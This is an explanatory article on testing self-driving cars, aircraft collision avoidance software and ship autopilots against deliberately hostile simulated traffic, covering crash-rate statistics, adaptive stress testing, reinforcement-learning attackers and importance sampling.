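# Testing autonomous agents against deliberately hostile surroundings

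## Rare failures and why testers make the surroundings hostile

Adversarial testing checks the safety of systems that act on their own, such as self-driving cars, aircraft collision avoidance software, game-playing programs and software agents built on language models. Testers place the system among other actors, make those actors behave aggressively, and record what goes wrong. They do this because mature systems seldom fail. A car that crashes once in several hundred thousand miles probably won't crash during a month of ordinary traffic, so testers have to either wait a long time for a failure or provoke one.

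Testing of this kind is part of safety validation, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes as investigating whether a system keeps to a stated safety property in the surroundings where it will operate. One such property is that a car never hits a pedestrian. Much of the work happens in simulation because real-world testing can be too dangerous while a system is still in development.

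### A car cuts in

Suppose an automated car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a driver in the next lane pulls in 20 metres ahead of it at only 25 metres per second. The automated car has to brake or change lane without creating a new danger. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) also use an aggressive cut-in as their example in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, and point out that hard braking can cause the car behind to hit the braking car.

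The automated car here is the *system under test*, whose failures the test is meant to reveal. Its *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that determines the car's next action from what it observes, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Every other actor, such as the car that cuts in, the car behind or a pedestrian on the hard shoulder, is an *environment agent*. An environment agent is an *attacker* if a tester has chosen its behaviour to make the system under test fail.

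In a *closed-loop test*, the agent and its surroundings react to each other at every step, perhaps ten times a second. If another car edges over, for example, the automated car slows, and the other car then adjusts to the slowing. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, contrast this with open-loop operation, where a policy produces a whole trajectory from its first observation and gets no feedback afterwards. A replayed recording has the same defect, because the recorded car keeps to its original path even if the automated car has already stopped or swerved.

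Testers usually run *black-box tests*, in which they see only what goes into the system and what comes out. Formal verification instead reasons about the system's internals. Corso and colleagues explain that it can prove that no failure exists, but it has to consider every possible execution and often cannot handle large systems. Black-box testing can handle large systems but cannot provide that proof.

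### How long a tester would have to wait

Suppose the automated car drives n miles without a crash. How bad could its true crash rate still be? Call the chance of a crash in any one mile p. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving all n without a crash is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%; at any higher rate, a clean record of that length would turn up less than one time in twenty. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and so

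p ≈ 3/n.

Liu and colleagues give a human rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles, from Michigan records for 2016 to 2021. After n miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on an automated car's crash rate is about 3/n, so a tester needs about a million crash-free miles to show that the car crashes no more often than a human driver. If the car crashes once, the requirement rises to about 1.6 million miles.

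A modest fleet can drive a million miles, but testing for deaths takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that it requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table applies the 3/n rule to several human benchmarks.

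| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones | 3.82 | 0.8 million | Kalra and Paddock |
| Crashes, Michigan | 3.00 | 1 million | Liu and colleagues |
| Reported crashes | 1.90 | 1.6 million | Kalra and Paddock |
| Reported injuries | 0.77 | 3.9 million | Kalra and Paddock |
| Deaths | 0.0109 | 275 million | Kalra and Paddock |

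These distances are minimums that assume the car never fails during the test. Estimating a failure rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a tester must observe (1.96/0.20)² ≈ 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence. At the human rate of deaths, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

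Even the minimum rests on assumptions that are hard to meet in real test programmes. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, arrive at the same factor of three and state that the test miles must be representative of real use and that faults must arrive randomly and independently. A million miles in sunshine puts no bound on the crash rate in snow. If the software changes halfway through the million miles, the tester can't combine the two halves into one record unless the change made no difference to safety, which is part of what the test was supposed to find out.

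Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has covered a distance of this order. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its own analysis, it had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, or roughly 3 crashes against a human benchmark of 58. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), published an independent analysis, *Rise of the machines*. They read the incident reports one by one, judged which of them a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers for 2021 to 2024.

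Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 64 events fix a rate to within about 25%, which is enough to distinguish it from the human rate of 4.06 per million that the trade publication Smart Cities Dive quotes from the study. The same miles give little information about the death rate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal data for the period, but under the 3/n rule, zero deaths in 50 million miles gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million, more than five times the national human death rate. In September 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported, in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, that Waymo still hadn't driven enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.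 Nearly all of this evidence also came after the cars had started carrying the public, which is late for a safety test.

Simulation makes it easy to test over many miles, but crashes in a faithful simulation are as rare as on real roads. Liu and colleagues built what testers call a *naturalistic environment*, in which the environment agents' dangerous behavior matches that of recorded people in frequency and severity. Its vehicles crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00, so the computer spends almost all its time simulating uneventful driving. Hostile environment agents remove that waste, but the resulting crash rate doesn't apply to ordinary roads unless the tester corrects for the added danger with a weighting method called importance sampling.

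### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Corso and colleagues define three aims for attacking a system in simulation, which are easier to tell apart with some notation. Let x be everything the environment agents do in one run, let f(x) be the resulting run, and let p(x) be the likelihood of x in real traffic, according to a model built from expert knowledge or recorded data.

- *Falsification* looks for any x at all for which f(x) breaks the safety property.
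- *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that break it.
- *Failure probability estimation* computes the chance that an x drawn from p breaks it.

The answers can differ widely. In an invented example, 1 in every million cut-ins is a violent swerve into a three-metre gap, and the automated car hits the other vehicle. Another 20 per million come at dusk with a twelve-metre gap, and the car brakes too late. A further 400 unusual combinations of gap, speed and weather each cause one crash per ten million cut-ins, which adds 40 per million. Falsification might find the violent swerve and stop there. Most-likely failure analysis should find the dusk case. The failure probability is 1 + 20 + 40 = 61 per million, so engineers who fix only the dusk case, the most common failure, still have two thirds of the crashes left.

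A tester who falsifies a system learns that it can fail in a particular way and has a run to give the engineers, but does not learn how often it fails. A search that finds no failures shows only that this method, with this much effort, found none. Ten thousand attacked runs without a crash do not give a bound of 3 in 10,000 on the crash rate in ordinary traffic, because the runs were not a sample of ordinary traffic. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the main drawback of falsification is that such methods tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

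Engineers can use the most likely failure to decide where to look first, provided the traffic model is right about what is likely. It doesn't give a failure rate either. Testers need an estimate of the failure probability to compare the system with human drivers or with a legal limit, so Corso and colleagues link estimation to acceptance and certification. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation serves all three aims, since the estimator collects failures as it runs and can identify the most likely among them. That is correct, but an estimator that has missed a whole cluster of failures gives a probability that is too low, and testers can't detect the error from the number alone. Estimation also depends most on the traffic model, because an error in p(x) directly affects the estimated rate, whereas a crash found by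 falsification is a crash in that simulator whatever p(x) was.

### Time to collision and near misses

Testers record how close vehicles came to each other, as well as crashes. The most common measure of this is *time to collision*, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which that gap is closing. In the cut-in above, the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 30 − 25 = 5 metres per second, so the cars would touch in 4 seconds if neither changed speed or direction. If the other driver had left only 10 metres, the time to collision would be 2 seconds. Testers usually keep the lowest value from each run.

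Time to collision does not capture every danger. A car following two metres behind another at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing, but it is in obvious danger if the leader brakes. Situations with the same time to collision can also require different amounts of braking. If a 10-metre gap is closing at 5 metres per second, the car has 2 seconds and must brake at 1.25 m/s² to just avoid contact (closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap). If a 30-metre gap is closing at 15 metres per second, the car also has 2 seconds but must brake at 3.75 m/s², three times as hard.

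Near misses are worth counting partly because they are more common than crashes. By the 96-event rule, measuring a rate of 3 crashes per million miles to within 20% takes 32 million miles. If runs with a time to collision below some threshold were a hundred times as common as crashes, measuring their rate to the same precision would take 320,000 miles.

Near misses also guide the search for failures. If the search records only "crash" or "no crash", almost every attempt gives the same result, with no indication of what to change. Corso and colleagues instead describe a cost function that grades every run and falls below a set threshold exactly when the safety property fails. For collision avoidance, a common choice is the miss distance, the smallest separation during the run. A pass at half a metre then scores as more dangerous than one at five metres, so the search can move towards the closer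 pass.

Near misses can't stand in for crashes without further evidence, because the ratio between them differs from driver to driver. A system that always reacts late will have many of both, while one that reacts perfectly except when it fails to see a motorcycle may have very few near misses and still hit the motorcycle at full speed. Automated cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Using human driving data to convert near misses into expected crashes could therefore give badly wrong results for automated cars.

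### Three ways to make another driver aggressive

The simplest way to make simulated traffic hostile is to change the parameters of a driver model. According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular traffic simulators typically move their vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. Two well-known sets of rules are the Intelligent Driver Model, for following the car ahead, and MOBIL, for changing lanes. Cutting the time gap in the Intelligent Driver Model from 1.5 seconds to 0.5 shortens the following distance at 30 metres per second from about 45 metres to about 15. MOBIL allows a lane change when the driver's own gain, plus a politeness factor times the gain or loss of the neighbours, exceeds a threshold, and when the car behind in the new lane would not have to brake harder than a set limit. With politeness at zero and a generous braking limit, the simulated driver cuts in where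 a courteous one would wait. These drivers react at every step, and anyone can see from the parameters what makes them aggressive. But they are aggressive towards all vehicles rather than the system under test in particular, and they may never hit upon the manoeuvre it handles badly. Rahmani and colleagues add that rule-based models have difficulty reproducing how much individual drivers vary, so changing a parameter may not produce a realistic aggressive driver.

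In *optimising a fixed path*, the tester writes the attacker's movements as a list of numbers, runs the simulation and records the miss distance, then changes the numbers and runs it again, keeping whatever brings the two vehicles closer. Ten seconds of driving, with a steering and an acceleration value ten times a second, takes 200 numbers, and the possible combinations multiply with every step. Liu and colleagues shorten the list by describing a cut-in with just two numbers, the initial gap and the relative speed. The other car changes lane along a sine-shaped path at constant speed, so they can cover the possibilities with a grid and need no optimiser. Corso and colleagues describe another adjustment, which subtracts a bonus for likely behaviour from the score being minimised and so directs the search towards failures that could plausibly happen. A fixed path is easy to repeat exactly,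 which helps engineers check a repair, but the attacker doesn't react to what the tested vehicle does. If a new software version brakes half a second earlier, the old path may no longer come near the vehicle, and the tester cannot tell from that run whether the fault has gone or the attack has merely missed.

The remaining option is to *train a policy that reacts*. The tester uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The attacker observes the positions and speeds around it, acts, and earns reward when the system under test fails or comes close to failing. Over many runs, it learns a rule for what to do in each situation instead of a single list of movements. The attacker can brake when the automated car brakes early, and follow when it moves over. This makes the test fully closed-loop, and one trained attacker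 can produce many different failures from different starting positions. However, training takes many runs, and the result is harder to inspect than a politeness factor. If the attacker is rewarded for collisions alone, the easiest policy to learn may be to ram the automated car from behind or swerve into it from half a metre away, which no driver could have avoided. Testers learn little about the system from such crashes, so designers often restrict attackers to *feasible scenarios*, in which some available action would have prevented the failure.

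## Stress testing an aircraft collision avoidance system

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The established version is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). While the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing a replacement, ACAS X, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched simulated encounters for the most likely ways a prototype could fail.

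A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Ordinary simulation rarely produces one. On a set of nearly six million encounters, a later ACAS X prototype had a failure probability of 0.000174, or about 1 in 5,700, compared with 0.000218 for TCAS.

### Pilots under the attacker's control

The software issues an advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. It gives only vertical instructions, and the units on the two aircraft exchange messages so that they don't send both pilots the same way. The simulated pilots always comply, starting five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one. Until then, they carry on with what they were doing.

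Every aircraft carried the software under test. At each one-second step, the attacker set each pilot's intended vertical speed, turn rate and acceleration. Once a pilot began to follow an advisory, the attacker could set only that pilot's turn rate and acceleration. It couldn't change the starting positions, corrupt the sensors or make a pilot ignore an advisory for longer than the response delay. The probability of each command came from a statistical model of pilots that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar recordings of American airspace.

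### The likeliest path to a failure

Lee and colleagues call whatever the attacker sets at one step a disturbance. Write sₜ for the state of the simulation at step t, xₜ for the disturbance, p(xₜ | sₜ) for its probability according to the pilot model, and E for the set of states that count as failures. The attacker has to choose x₀, x₁ and so on to maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ being in E.

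This is most-likely failure analysis with the likelihood of a run written out step by step. Reinforcement learning collects a sum of rewards, whereas this objective is a product. Lee and colleagues get from one to the other with a reward that has three cases:

- R, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest, if the run ends without one;
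- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every earlier step.

The third case makes unlikely behaviour expensive. In natural logarithms, a disturbance of probability 0.5 costs the attacker 0.7, and one of probability 0.001 costs 6.9. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, adding these costs over a run gives the logarithm of the product above. A logarithm always rises when its argument rises, so the path with the highest sum is also the path with the highest product. (Lee and colleagues credit the convexity of the logarithm for this step, but the logarithm is concave, and the step only needs it to be increasing.)

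The first two cases push the attacker towards failures, but they must be large enough to outweigh differences in log-probability. Suppose R is 0, a path to failure has a log-probability of −40, and a run of ordinary flying has a log-probability of −10 and misses by 200 feet. The failure scores −40 and the miss scores −210, so the attacker chooses the failure. If the tester had entered the distance in nautical miles, the miss would score −10.03 and the attacker would choose ordinary flying. Later versions of the method remove this risk by adding a large fixed penalty for ending without a failure.

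The miss distance is only a rough guide to how close a pass came to failure, because the failure zone is much wider than it is tall. A pass directly overhead at 150 feet scores −150 and a level pass at 510 feet scores −510, even though the overhead pass was 50 feet from being a failure and the level pass was only 10.

Suppose one path to a near mid-air collision needs three disturbances of probability 0.1 each, and everything else in the run is certain. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and its log-probability is 3 × −2.3 = −6.9. A second path needs only two disturbances, but each has probability 0.01, so its probability is 0.0001 and its log-probability is −9.2. The attacker prefers the first path because it is more probable, even though it needs more disturbances.

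Suppose there are fifty distinct paths of the second kind. Together they have a probability of 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005, five times that of the single most likely failure. If there are no other failures, the true failure probability is 0.006, and a tester who reported 0.001 would underestimate it by a factor of six.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that finding the most likely failure is useful partly because no other failure can be more likely. This limits the probability of each failure path but not their total, since there may be any number of paths. The limit also fails if the search settles on a failure that isn't the most likely one, which they acknowledge can happen. Testers who want a failure rate need importance sampling instead.

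### Tree search over random seeds

The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program, so the attacker could neither read its internal state nor restore an earlier one. Lee and colleagues worked around this by controlling the simulator's random number generator. Before each step, the attacker picks a *seed*, a number that fixes what the generator will produce next. The simulator still draws the pilots' commands from the pilot model, but the same seed in the same situation always gives the same commands. A list of seeds therefore replays a run exactly. Choosing seeds also keeps the attacker within the pilot model, since it can only select commands that the model might have produced anyway.

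To choose the seeds, the attacker uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree stands for the seeds used so far, and each branch for a possible next seed. Every iteration starts the encounter again from the beginning. At a node that the search has visited before, it follows the seed with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward that followed from that seed, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and c sets how much the search explores. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. At a node with 100 visits, a seed with 4 tries gets a bonus of 107 and a seed with 25 tries gets 43, so the search keeps returning to neglected options. When a run leaves the tree, the program adds one node and fills in the rest of the encounter with random seeds, which amounts to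 ordinary simulated flying. It then updates the averages along the path.

There are so many possible seeds that the search would learn nothing if it tried a new one on every visit. It therefore limits the number of different seeds at a node to roughly 0.5 × N^0.85 after N visits, or about 25 after 100, and retries earlier seeds on the remaining visits. The program returns the best complete run it has found, which is a fixed path for one starting position.

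Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with plain random simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods equal computing time on the same laptop. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none.

### Near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters

In the main experiment, the attacker had 2,000 iterations for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. This 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions came from a distribution that favours conflicts and the attacker had many attempts at each encounter. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters.

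Several failures came from bad timing around the pilot's delay in responding. In one, the software advised a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The climb therefore began below the other aircraft and brought the two together. The software reversed its advice, but the pilot's response was delayed again, and the aircraft came within the failure distance 36 seconds into the encounter. In other cases, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended steeply, a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory before complying, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards one that was about to pass.

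Lee and colleagues judged many of these cases to be very rare in operation. They considered the sudden dives and climbs even rarer than their pilot model implied, because real pilots get an earlier warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. Such an omission can change which failure the search ranks as most likely. The published likelihoods can't be read as the chance of a failure per encounter. The timing failure's value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, for example, is a probability density, whose size depends on the units and the number of steps.

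With three aircraft heading for the same point, the attacker found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. The most instructive failures involved the coordination messages, which the software exchanges in pairs. Normally, if one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it stays level and they climb or descend around it. In these encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the software gave them the same vertical rate to fly, so they closed in without gaining separation. The likelihood was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a three-aircraft failure of about the same length in which one aircraft had others closing on it from above and below. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and they and the TCAS team were working on it. This is a good sign for the test method, because the search found a real design flaw without being directed to it.

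### Failures that one system has and another lacks

Engineers who replace one system with another also want to know what the change makes worse. Lee and colleagues developed *differential stress testing* to find encounters in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. Two copies of the simulator, one with each system, run side by side on the same seeds. The pilots fly identically until the two systems give different advice. After that, the same seed can produce different commands because their situations differ.

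The attacker gains R if the system under test fails and loses R if the baseline fails. For runs that end without a failure, the reward is −d for the system under test and +d for the baseline, so the attacker tries to bring the aircraft together in the test system's simulator and keep them apart in the baseline's. At each earlier step, the attacker receives the sum of the two log-probabilities. Tree search needs no changes because it still works with one reward and one list of seeds.

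Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these paths, and TCAS alone failed in 39. The researchers considered this consistent with ordinary simulation, in which ACAS X was 17% to 54% less likely to fail than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. But paths from the same starting position may be close variants of each other, so counting starting positions is safer. There were 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If failures were equally likely to go against either system, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

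Engineers learn more from the individual cases than from the totals. In one ACAS X failure, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could comply. It then strengthened the same advice, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no advice and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues link such failures to ACAS X alerting later, which also spares pilots many unnecessary alerts. In one set of encounters, ACAS X alerted 121,267 aircraft and TCAS alerted 252,656. In one TCAS failure, two aircraft were flying almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed them. Because the pilots' responses were delayed, the aircraft crossed twice more before coming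 too close. In the same encounter, ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

Lee and colleagues state that their results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and ignores anyone who hasn't stepped off the kerb. At each step the attacker set six numbers for each pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. In the pedestrian model, people on average hold their course. Instead of a log-probability,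 the reward used a penalty that grows with the action's distance from this average, measured in standard deviations, so a total reward closer to zero means a more likely crash.

They compared tree search with *deep reinforcement learning*, in which the attacker's policy is a neural network. The network takes in the relative position and velocity of the car and each pedestrian, and outputs the centre of a bell-shaped distribution from which the program draws the next six numbers. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network to make actions that brought more reward than expected more likely. A limit on how far the policy can change in one update keeps training steady.

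| Starting position | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found a more likely crash than tree search every time. Part of the gap in reward came from sensor errors that tree search couldn't reduce exactly to zero, but even without those errors, tree search's rewards were only −71, −15 and −104.

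The difference in speed is less clear than it looks. Koren and colleagues state that deep learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but in the second row it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average steps for a single run of tree search by 100, reasoning that a tester would repeat the search that often to trust the answer. A single run took an average of 4.9 million steps in the first row, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. Compared with a single run, deep learning was 6 times faster in the first row, 43 times slower in the second and 16 times faster in the third. Unlike tree search, it also had access to the simulator's state.

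Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed that advantage with a recurrent network, which has a memory and needs only its own previous action as input. They divided the range of starting positions and speeds into 32 regions and ran each solver from the centre of each region. Tree search found collisions in 21 regions, the earlier network in 29 and the recurrent network in 30. Tree search had the best average reward, at −193, against −230 for the earlier network and −236 for the recurrent network. However, each average covers only the collisions that solver found, and tree search may have missed the difficult ones.

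They then trained one recurrent network on the whole range of starting conditions, so that a tester would not have to train a new attacker for each. When they sampled many starts within each region and kept the best, the network found a collision in all 32 regions. Starting from the exact centre of each region is harder, and the network found collisions from only 25 of the centres, fewer than either of the other networks. But those collisions were more likely, with an average reward of −148.

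### Unavoidable and repeated crashes

In the first crossing experiment, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collision in two of the three scenarios. With a single pedestrian near the kerb, for example, the attacker made the pedestrian walk into the road and turn towards the car. Only the scenario with the more distant pedestrian exposed a fault that engineers could repair, since the car ignored someone walking towards the road until it had little time left to brake. The reward counts every collision equally and otherwise depends only on how likely the path was. If a car avoids most pedestrians who behave normally, the most likely remaining collision may well be one that the car could not have prevented.

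Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, confirmed the problem in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. A failure meant that the leading car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car came within half a metre of the leading car. They asked for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian moved up to the leading car after it had stopped well short of the crossing.

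To reduce the repetition, they added a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. To measure how much two failures differ, the program cuts each path into the same number of segments, takes the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between corresponding centres. With the bonus, the 25 failures included 4 in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car followed too closely. Engineers thus received ten useful failures instead of none, but the pedestrian still caused the other 15, which were of little use to them. The bonus also means that the search no longer ranks failures by likelihood alone.

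To account for blame, Corso and colleagues changed what counts as a failure. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules with formulas for safe distances and required responses for each party when the distance becomes unsafe. A collision counted only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set fraction of the run. They trained attackers on a scene with one car and one pedestrian and sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every run that ended in a collision, and in most of those runs it broke them for more than a quarter of the run.

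This second remedy worked better, but a car can break a rule in a crash it could not have avoided. In Corso and colleagues' example, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian in front of it because the attacker had added errors to its sensor readings. Under the rules, the car is at fault for that collision, although perhaps no software could have recovered the pedestrian's true position from those readings. Formal limits on the attacker address avoidability more directly. Corso and colleagues also tested their two rewards in different scenes with different solvers and left combining them to future work, so they had not shown that one attacker could find failures that were both varied and the car's fault.

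### Ships that follow waypoints

An attacker that sets acceleration at every step can also move in ways that no person would. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) let the attacker choose only waypoints. It directs two ships towards a third that carries collision avoidance software. Each attacking ship gets up to five waypoints, each within 30 degrees of its current heading, and an autopilot follows them. An earlier version with one attacking ship produced near collisions but no actual ones.

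Sitorus and colleagues trained three deep reinforcement learning attackers on 100 traffic situations. The recurrent attacker caused collisions in 68 of them, and the two attackers without memory caused collisions in 58 and 54. The attackers were scored on the same situations they trained on, and the recurrent attacker's lead of ten over the next best could be due to chance.

The reward keeps the three-case structure but replaces the probability from recorded traffic with a penalty for sharp changes in angle between one waypoint and the next, so a "likely" path here is a smooth one. The attacker also earns a bonus for aiming at a point where it can intercept the other ship, which the original method would have rewarded only if real ships did the same. The collisions are therefore closer to what falsification with smooth steering would find than to the most likely failures at sea. The software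 under test was also a simple demonstration version that could respond to only one ship at a time. Sitorus and colleagues knew of this weakness beforehand, and two ships approaching together are well suited to exploiting it.

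## Traffic that attacks with a known probability

Stress testing finds the most likely failure but not the failure rate. To estimate the rate from hostile traffic, testers use *importance sampling*. For every aggressive manoeuvre, they record its probability in the test and its probability in ordinary traffic, then use both to correct the crash rate seen in the test. Engineers call this *accelerated evaluation* when they use it to test automated cars in fewer miles.

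Researchers at the University of Michigan developed two methods of this kind. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) had almost every simulated car drive the way people do in recorded traffic, while one selected car attacked at chosen moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to set the probability of each attack.

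### Twenty crashes, each weighted 0.001

Suppose that recorded drivers in a certain situation cut in on the car behind once in 10,000 times, and that 2% of these cut-ins would end in a crash with the automated car. The natural crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002, or 2 per million. A tester who runs the situation 10,000 times with natural drivers will see one cut-in on average and almost certainly no crash.

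The tester now raises the probability of a cut-in to 0.1. In 10,000 tests there are about 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes, so the raw crash rate is 2,000 per million. Cut-ins were a thousand times more common in the test than on the road, so each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. This weight is the *likelihood ratio*, the natural probability of an event divided by its probability in the test. The weighted crashes add up to 20 × 0.001 = 0.02, which over 10,000 tests gives 2 per million, the natural rate. With cut-ins at their natural probability, it would have taken about 10 million tests to produce 20 crashes.

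The same reasoning works for any kind of run. As before, let x be everything the environment agents do in one run and p(x) its probability in real traffic. Let q(x) be its probability in the test, and c(x) the chance that it ends in a crash. The natural crash rate is

Σ p(x) × c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x),

where the sum covers all possible runs. The right-hand side multiplies and divides by q(x), which changes nothing, but it is now an average over runs drawn from the test. A tester can therefore carry out n hostile tests and calculate

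estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × Iᵢ,

where W(x) = p(x) / q(x) is the likelihood ratio, and Iᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. Liu and colleagues use the same estimate in their assessment of automated cars.

A run contains many decisions, so p(x) and q(x) are each a product of one probability per decision. Where the test doesn't change a driver's behaviour, the two probabilities are equal and cancel. The weight of a run therefore depends only on the moments when a car might have attacked, including those when it held back. In the example, holding back has a natural probability of 0.9999 and a test probability of 0.9, so its ratio is 1.11. If the attacker holds back twice and then cuts in, the run has a weight of 1.11 × 1.11 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0012. Testers can check the weights by averaging them over all runs, with or without a crash, since the average should be close to 1.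 For a single decision in the example, the expected weight is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1.

The estimate is *unbiased* if q(x) > 0 for every x with p(x) × c(x) > 0, meaning that any run that could happen in real traffic and end in a crash is also possible in the test. Unbiased means that the estimates would average out at the natural rate if the tester repeated the whole series of tests many times, although a single estimate can still be far off.

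An overly aggressive attacker can easily break this condition. If the attacker always cuts in, 10,000 tests give about 200 crashes with a weight of 0.0001 each, and the estimate is again 2 per million, apparently with better precision. But if the automated car sometimes also crashes when its neighbour stays in lane, the estimate leaves those crashes out because they can't happen in this test.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) may have left some crashes out of the rate they estimated in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*. They made all the surrounding traffic aggressive by drawing each driver's time gap in the Intelligent Driver Model from a range of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, then used likelihood ratios to convert the crashes to a rate for natural traffic. If those limits are strict, no driver in the test aims for a one-second gap, and the converted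 rate omits every crash involving such drivers.

### One attacker at a time

Making every car aggressive also increases the number of tests needed, because each run's weight is the product of many factors. About 350 manoeuvres take place near the automated car in each mile of simulated motorway. Suppose the test alters all of them slightly, with each decision multiplying the weight by either 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, as it should be, but the average squared factor is (0.64 + 1.44) / 2 = 1.04. Over 350 independent decisions, the average squared weight is therefore 1.04³⁵⁰, or about 900,000. The number of tests needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion, because a few runs with enormous weights dominate the estimate. With only six altered decisions, the average squared weight is 1.27.

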